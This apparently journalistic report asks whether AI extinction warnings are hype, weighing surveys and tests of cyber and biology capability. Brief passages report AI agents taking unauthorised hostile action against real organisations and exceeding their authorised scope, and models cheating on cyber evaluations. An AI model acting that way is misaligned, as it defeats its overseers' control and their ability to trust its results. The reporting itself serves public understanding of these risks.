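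CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were hopeful about scientific advances. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports an online survey of 1,800 Russians in November 2026, in which 59 percent called fears of losing control of AI justified and 31 percent exaggerated. The share who thought them justified rose from 49 percent of people under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60.

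So the message has reached enough people to affect what the public thinks of AI. It is harder to say how much of the worry comes from the warnings. In July 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the statement, and 70 percent did, as Kestin and Soares note. Many of those voters had probably worried about intelligent machines long before any chief executive warned of the risk.

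### Whether people who fear AI think it more capable

If the effect claim is true, people who take extinction seriously should, other things being equal, rate present systems as more capable. Published surveys come close to testing this but mostly compare whole groups, and the groups that take extinction more seriously tend to rate present systems as less capable.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated the likelihood, risk and benefit of 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, but also as less risky and more beneficial.

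Two other comparisons fit this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, the public expected less progress than experts on 71 percent of the questions. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. If warnings had given the public a greatly inflated idea of AI, we would expect its forecasts to be higher than the experts'. But the public might have expected even less without the warnings.

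A pattern across groups may not hold for the individuals in them. Experts differ from the public in income, education and daily contact with AI, and within each group the people most frightened of AI could still be the most impressed by it. Two sources give hints about individuals. In the study by Tully and colleagues, the people who knew least about AI feared it more and rated it as less capable. In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If chatbot users are as pessimistic as other Americans, at least 38 percent of them both find chatbots at least somewhat helpful and think AI is likely to destroy humanity. This shows that the same person can hold both beliefs, but not that one encourages the other.

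Even a strong correlation among individuals would be hard to interpret. Warnings could make people think more highly of present AI, as critics say. But people could also be startled by what a chatbot can do and then worry about its successors, or a third factor could produce both beliefs. In a hypothetical poll, 500 people follow news about AI closely and 500 ignore it. Among the followers, 80 percent think present AI is very capable and 80 percent think a catastrophe is likely. Among the rest, both figures are 20 percent. Neither belief affects the other in either group. Yet across all 1,000 people, 68 percent of those who expect a catastrophe call AI very capable, compared with 32 percent of those who don't.

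General unease about AI could produce a similar pattern. Travis M. found that all 16 concerns were correlated with one another, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. Answers about superintelligence may therefore largely reflect views about AI in general. This unease could also hide a real effect of warnings, because people who dislike a technology tend to rate it as less useful. Brauner and colleagues cite research on other technologies which found that people see useful ones as safer and risky ones as less beneficial.

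### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied. The group did not publish the results until September 2026.

The most quoted question is how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 figures in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and from AI Impacts' notes on the method. Portfolio reports the later figures.

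| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 entered the analysis |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Mean probability of extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in answers can move the median that far. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later survey, 51 percent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so the median barely reached 10 percent. About a quarter of them gave at least 25 percent.

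Unlike the groups compared earlier, researchers as a group came to expect both powerful AI sooner and more danger from it. But they were forecasting future systems, and the real progress they saw between the two surveys could have changed both answers.

Others often leave out part of the question when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so the survey doesn't support his version. No company was involved in this overstatement.

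People who fear AI may also have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34 percent rather than 51 percent. Even if they were three times as likely, it would still be about 26 percent. A commenter on a forum copy of an AI Impacts post about the survey thought a threefold difference was implausible, because the invitation mentioned progress in AI and not danger.

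Wording matters at least as much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that seemingly unimportant changes in a question's framing affect researchers' answers, so the group asks several versions. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would probably do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the answer was 2098. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. A 10 percent estimate produced by the same method is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

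Researchers, like the public, worry more about other harms from AI than about existential risk. In the same survey, 83 percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A third thought a slower pace of development would be best over the next five years, and a third preferred a faster one. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance could still name a different main concern, such as biased software, if she thinks about it every working day.

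Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent and much smaller survey, a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22 percent thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. Some 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. The raw answers could show whether the respondents who think AI is already at human level are also the most worried, though a sample of 103 would be weak evidence. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which may describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most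 advanced AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites them alongside an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century.

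### Company staff and academics

If fear of extinction were mainly a way to sell AI, people who work for AI companies should express more of it than academics do, but the available surveys barely test this. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. This makes the two groups harder to compare, but it also makes the concern in the survey harder to attribute to the companies' marketing. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 academics and the 64 other people in their Harvard audience, but the others included retirees and people who worked outside science, so they don't represent the AI industry.

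*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several very high estimates that company researchers have given in public. Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's and Williams's figures are far higher than the 10 percent median in the AI Impacts survey, but all three researchers chose to speak, and each answered a different question.

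Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, recorded interviews with 22 current and former AI company staff and has released 12. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that safety teams are overrepresented, and that Palisade says the sample isn't representative. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be wary of her because a laboratory pays her. Such a warning would be unusual in an advertisement, though candour can also win trust.

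Alarming estimates also come from people outside the companies. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The highest estimates, 60 to 80 percent, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology. Some people from the industry are unworried, such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who calls the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and thinks centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

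Portfolio reports that the median member of the expert panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. Critics could cite this gap as evidence of hype, since a chief executive who needs investors has a reason to forecast fast progress. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to start an AI company, and once they run one they see models that nobody outside has used. A similar selection effect would apply to a gap in fear, if somebody found one, because people who think AI might kill everyone often take jobs in safety teams for that reason.

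A fairer comparison would match people by the work they do. Researchers could put the AI Impacts question anonymously to safety researchers and engineers at both companies and universities, then ask them again after some had changed employers. If an academic's estimate rose soon after she joined a company and fell when she left, commercial interest would be a plausible reason, though what she saw there could also explain the change.

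Even without that comparison, the surveys make it hard to believe that researchers as a group are pretending. AI Impacts reports only totals, so respondents can't win customers by giving a high estimate of the risk, and many who give one don't sell AI products. Academics do benefit when people think their field is important, but they could get the same benefit by promising cures. The surveys can't show whether a particular chief executive is sincere, because that person's answer would be one among thousands.

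Even sincere researchers can all make the same mistake. They read the same warnings as everyone else, so the rise in their median estimate may partly reflect one another's alarm. Some of the Nordic researchers whom Svenska Dagbladet asked thought far too little was known to give any estimate.

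## Danger claims checked against what the systems could do

Companies have warned about particular systems they had already built, and outsiders have since tested several of them. The results help in judging the overstatement claim, that warnings convey more capability than AI has. Broader fears are harder to check, because surveys can't show whether the researchers who hold them are mistaken, and nobody can run a test of extinction.

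A company can reasonably say "we can't rule out that this model could help a terrorist" if its tests leave room for doubt. It needs proof to say "this model can help a terrorist," though both statements may produce the same headline.

### GPT-2 and fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user types. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company said it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about "malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news stories, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version at once and said it wasn't sure that withholding the full model was the right decision. Newspapers reported more bluntly that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release.

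OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, which left time between releases to look for misuse. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released its own full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so the final release probably added little danger.

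The fear had some basis. In late 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. When he asked people to tell such comments from real ones, they did no better than chance.

So OpenAI was roughly right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it feared didn't follow on any scale it could detect. The staged release may have helped at first, but it can't explain why no wave of misuse followed once anyone could download the full model. Perhaps propagandists didn't need it because they already had cheap human writers. OpenAI has since reported closing accounts that used its later models for covert propaganda, so the warning may have been too early for GPT-2 but right about those models.

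Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, calls both the GPT-2 announcement and Anthropic's announcement about Mythos a new form of "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. In the 1970s, the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl accused IBM's salespeople of spreading FUD among his company's potential customers. Kherroubi Garcia also compares much of today's AI to "vapourware", products that companies announce to undermine a competitor and then deliver late or never. That comparison doesn't fit GPT-2 or Mythos, because both existed and outsiders eventually got to test them.

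### A precautionary rating and a laboratory trial

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a High model as one that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and chose the rating as a precaution.

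In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped 153 novices complete a series of laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. They randomly chose who could use AI models from mid-2025 and who had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the core task, compared with five of the 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

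The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. A six-point gain would nearly double the success rate of people without AI. Hong and colleagues would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

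Companies usually base such ratings on written tests, which are much cheaper than laboratory trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four written tests that the company used to decide whether its newest model should count as High. It compared each score with a threshold based on how human experts did. Astra refused some questions because it had been trained not to help with dangerous work, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

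| Written test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI again chose High as a precaution. But Astra passed the practical knowledge test only because of the adjustment. Its score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and OpenAI added 16 for questions that the model refused or didn't fully answer. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures have become too easy to be informative. It says that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

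This method is meant to err toward overestimating danger. That suits a company deciding how many safeguards to install, since the company might regret underestimating a model much more than overestimating it. But the rating misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of what the model can do. The virology result is still striking, because human experts averaged only 22.1 percent on that test. However, answering hard questions about an experiment is different from guiding a beginner through one, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

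OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need a Critical rating, its highest, in biology. That level, above High, covers systems that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without people. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of the current tests for Critical.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claims about computer security are easier to check than claims about biology, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's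 latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'*, Anthropic claimed that the model had found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser.

Critics objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. A tool that produces thousands of reports is much less impressive if most of them are false and waste engineers' time. Altman dismissed the announcement as marketing through fear. Critics also pointed out that it came shortly before a planned share sale, though the timing is relevant only to the company's motive.

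Anthropic's own documentation shows that one of its headline figures, quoted alone, exaggerates the threat to Firefox users. In a test of attacks on a copy of the Firefox browser that lacked important defences, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72 percent of attempts, compared with about 1 percent for Anthropic's previous model. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4 percent.

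The most sceptical check came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He had signed up for access to Mythos but instead received the results of a scan that someone else ran. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reported that the model had found a single vulnerability and concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing. He saw no sign that Mythos found problems better than the tools he already used.

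Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement. It distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed them together.

To measure how well models develop exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the companies, so the index is not wholly independent of their claims. Still, Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large improvement in exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring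 LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release of Mythos Preview.

The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded in May across 21 notable organisations were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security start-up AISLE said even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

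Curl was an unusually hard test because people and AI tools had already examined its code thoroughly. By Epoch AI's count, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The share of reports that are right depends heavily on how many flaws remain to be found. Suppose a tool finds four fifths of the real flaws in any large program and also raises four false alarms. If the program has 100 flaws, 80 of the tool's 84 reports will be right. If only one flaw is left, at least four fifths of its reports will be wrong, even though the tool is just as good.

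Curl's developers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false positives Mythos Preview produced. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can try to build an exploit, which helps show whether a suspected flaw is real. The critics were right to ask for false-positive rates, but the evidence that later appeared mostly favoured the model.

### The British tests of Mythos Preview

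The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It got stuck on a second simulation, of a network with industrial equipment.

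AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished the first simulation in six of 10 attempts and the second in three of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be chance, but no model had finished the second before.

These networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies on its own, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI later reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to check how a model reached its score.

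Some sceptics compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which seemed to be about as good but whose launch didn't cause a catastrophe. The Decoder reported AISI results in which GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step simulation in three of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, part of the disagreement arose because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had become too easy to show a difference between the two. On newer, harder tests the version that Glasswing partners received was clearly better at developing exploits.

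Even so, the comparison weakens the impression that Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous. AISI found that recent freely available models perform about as well on security tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, withholding a model gives defenders a few months to fix their software. That benefit is smaller than some of the coverage implied, but it was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

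Some versions of the Mythos story were therefore overstated. Anthropic was right that the model was much better at developing exploits, but the evidence doesn't establish a similar improvement in finding flaws. No outside test supports the claim that the model could break into any bank.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a first for any of its models. It had first treated a model as High in February. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. "Hardened" means that the makers have added extra defences.

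This was a stronger statement than the biology rating because OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold, rather than presenting this rating as a precaution.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one recalled from its training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

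OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. The browser attack succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. On the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI hasn't named either product because users may still be exposed, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

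The fullest outside check is by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions relied on previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
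|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels only roughly indicate how difficult a challenge is for a machine. There were also just seven elite challenges.

Irregular confirmed a large increase in capability but found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating depends on attacks against hardened targets, and OpenAI reports two that succeeded. Both findings can be true, because the testers used different targets and may have drawn the line between hardened and fully hardened differently. Irregular's successful browser attack, for instance, was on a browser with one of its main protections switched off. But successful attacks on two unnamed products are not much public evidence of success against "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI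 may have more evidence that it can't safely publish, and its system card does include Irregular's negative finding.

Another outside test suggests how quickly these claims become dated. Irregular also runs a set of long attack scenarios, on which Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 29.2 percent, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Astra, a competitor's model, reached 59 percent. It was being released five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, describing it as a leap, though Astra's most advanced security skills were restricted.

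OpenAI was less alarming about self-improvement, the capability closest to most extinction scenarios. Its system card puts Astra below even the High level, although in one test the model solved 78 percent of a set of real research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days to fix. If OpenAI had wanted every rating to frighten people, it would probably have found a way to count that result as High.

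Companies can also make a system sound safer than outside tests suggest. OpenAI said Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra took unsanctioned hostile action more often than previous OpenAI models did. The tests differed, so OpenAI's results may be accurate for the situations it tried. As of 26 October, AISI had publicly listed no general evaluation of Astra's security skills, which would be the most useful check on the Critical rating.

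### Forecasts and outcomes

Some of the progress forecasts behind the extinction warnings can now be compared with what happened. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in early 2026. It found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, though most of the events the scenario described were about on schedule. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take a little over three.

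So a prominent warning overstated how fast AI would improve. An extra year matters to investors and legislators, but it would hardly reassure someone who expects the scenario to end in extinction. The grading also covered only 2025, before Mythos Preview and Astra existed.

Many people who expected less of AI made larger errors in the other direction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, said recent test results suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This makes the companies' faster forecasts look less like salesmanship than they once did, but it doesn't show that the companies are right about the years ahead.

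An earlier tournament by the same institute allows a rough comparison between people who feared AI more and people who feared it less. In 2022 the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said about 3 percent and the median superforecaster about 0.4 percent. The experts put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score.

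The more worried group was less surprised, but both groups had thought the result very unlikely. The groups also differed in their knowledge of AI, which may explain the difference in surprise better than worry does. Someone who correctly predicts how quickly machines will learn mathematics can still be wrong about whether they will seize power.

### What the cases leave open

Nearly all the claims tested so far are about misuse or a narrow skill, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would pursue power or whether people could stop it. AISI's *Incident Report* and the companies' own disclosures show that AI agents took unauthorised action against real outside organisations in 2026. Those incidents make some loss of control harder to dismiss, but they are far less severe than permanent human disempowerment.

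These cases are also the famous ones, and a warning becomes famous if it is dramatic, if the company withholds a product, or if critics make fun of it. Nobody has collected all the danger claims AI companies have made, including the dull ones, so we can't say how often such claims are exaggerated. The companies would look much worse with two more examples like GPT-2 and much better with two more like the exploit tests of Mythos Preview.

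Precautionary ratings should be judged by a different standard from factual claims. Suppose a company applies extra safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If every model it rates this way has exactly a 10 percent chance, about nine in ten will turn out not to be dangerous, even though the company judged the odds correctly. Critics can fairly ask whether the company told the public how uncertain it was. OpenAI disclosed its uncertainty for biology, but in documents that few of its customers will read.

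The last column of the table judges what the companies and forecasters said, which is often milder than what their audiences heard.

| Claim | Who checked it | Result | Was the claim overstated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people to deceive on a large scale (OpenAI, 2019) | OpenAI and Weiss | Readers couldn't spot its comments, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | Not on capability; probably on the immediate danger |
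| ChatGPT agent might help novices create biological threats (OpenAI, 2025) | Hong and colleagues, using mid-2025 models | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without | As a precaution, no; as a claim of proven ability, yes |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in developing exploits (Anthropic, 2026) | Epoch AI and AISI | About seven months ahead of trend; finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 | No, but AISI's networks had no active defenders |
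| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws (Anthropic, 2026) | Epoch AI and Stenberg | Very capable, but the gain over earlier models is unclear | Possibly |
| Astra can break into many hardened systems (OpenAI, 2026) | Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34; no success against fully hardened targets | Large gain confirmed; "many hardened systems" not confirmed |
| The pace of progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AI Futures Project | About 65% of the predicted pace | Yes |
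| The pace of progress (median expert on the forecasting panel) | Forecasting Research Institute | Test results ran ahead of the forecasts | No, understated |

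## What companies say, lobby for and give up

Tests of a model can show whether a company described it accurately, but not why the company spoke up or whether it benefited. Evidence of motive and benefit has to come from what executives say, which laws they back, and what they give up when caution costs money.

### The executives who play the danger down

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, most of its leaders would engage in it. He collected public statements by the heads of the most valuable technology companies and found only one, Elon Musk, who explicitly said that AI threatened human existence.

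Leaders of most of the other companies dismissed the idea of existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026, told a New Yorker writer that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. Nvidia perhaps gained the most from the AI boom, with its market value growing about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, even though its chief executive wasn't predicting catastrophe.

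Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such predictions would hurt his business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

The catalogue is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry promotes fear of extinction, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which the hype argument is mostly about. Microsoft and Amazon already had large sales and little need for a dramatic story, whereas a laboratory with no product has to persuade investors and engineers that its work is very important. Such a company might talk about extinction while it is young and drop the subject once it has customers and lobbyists.

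Altman's statements fit that pattern. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June, while setting up the company, he joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in an essay he published in September 2024, the only specific drawback he mentioned was changes in the labour market.

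The pattern would look the same if Altman had changed his mind, or if investors and lawyers had told him to be careful. Lovely thinks OpenAI has gained more than anyone from talk of extinction, but still guesses that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine in private. That is one anonymous person's account, but Coxon later said much the same under his own name.

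Anthropic's record doesn't fit the pattern. In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay about how good a future with AI could be, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". His warnings became stronger as the company grew richer. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) put its valuation at 300 billion dollars in a December 2025 funding round. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios reported that the essay warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. Amodei also told readers to avoid doomerism, by which he meant treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. By September he was warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

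Anthropic had plenty of money at the time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, calculates from the company's accounts that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A critic can therefore say that Anthropic needed a dramatic story again in 2026.

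### Altman's charge against a competitor

Altman made the best-known accusation of this kind in April 2026, when he said that Anthropic was using fear to market Mythos. He had himself signed the extinction statement three years earlier. He knows better than most people how an AI company attracts attention, but his company sold competing models, so he had as much reason to belittle Mythos as Anthropic had to praise it.

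In September, on similar grounds, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may have learned from its own tests that such restrictions can be necessary, or it may have seen Anthropic become the most discussed company in the industry and wanted the same attention. Either way, Altman can't easily keep claiming that withholding a dangerous model is just a marketing trick.

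Critics think both companies are following an old routine. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls it "scare, hype, release" and traces it back seven years, to GPT-2. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that some of the same people were involved both times. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for holding it back.

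That continuity could mean that Clark and Amodei had found a publicity stunt that worked, or that they have worried about releasing powerful models since 2019, long before Anthropic had anything to sell.

Naureckas, of the media watchdog FAIR, discusses an argument by Brian Phillips of The Ringer about why companies make such announcements. Phillips argues that a product that could destroy humanity might be worth a trillion dollars, while one that makes life a bit easier but still has kinks isn't. He grants that the warnings make people dislike the industry, but thinks companies accept this because the warnings also stop people from saying that the product is neat but full of bugs. This explains why a company might tolerate the hostile reactions that experiments have found. The explanation works best for products that buyers can't judge for themselves, whereas software engineers who use Claude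 every day can judge how well it works.

### What makes an act a costly signal

Anyone can issue a warning, so researchers who study credibility look for acts that an insincere speaker would find too expensive. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, counts a statement or action as a costly signal if going back on it would damage the sender's finances, reputation or political standing. It describes four ways of creating such a cost:

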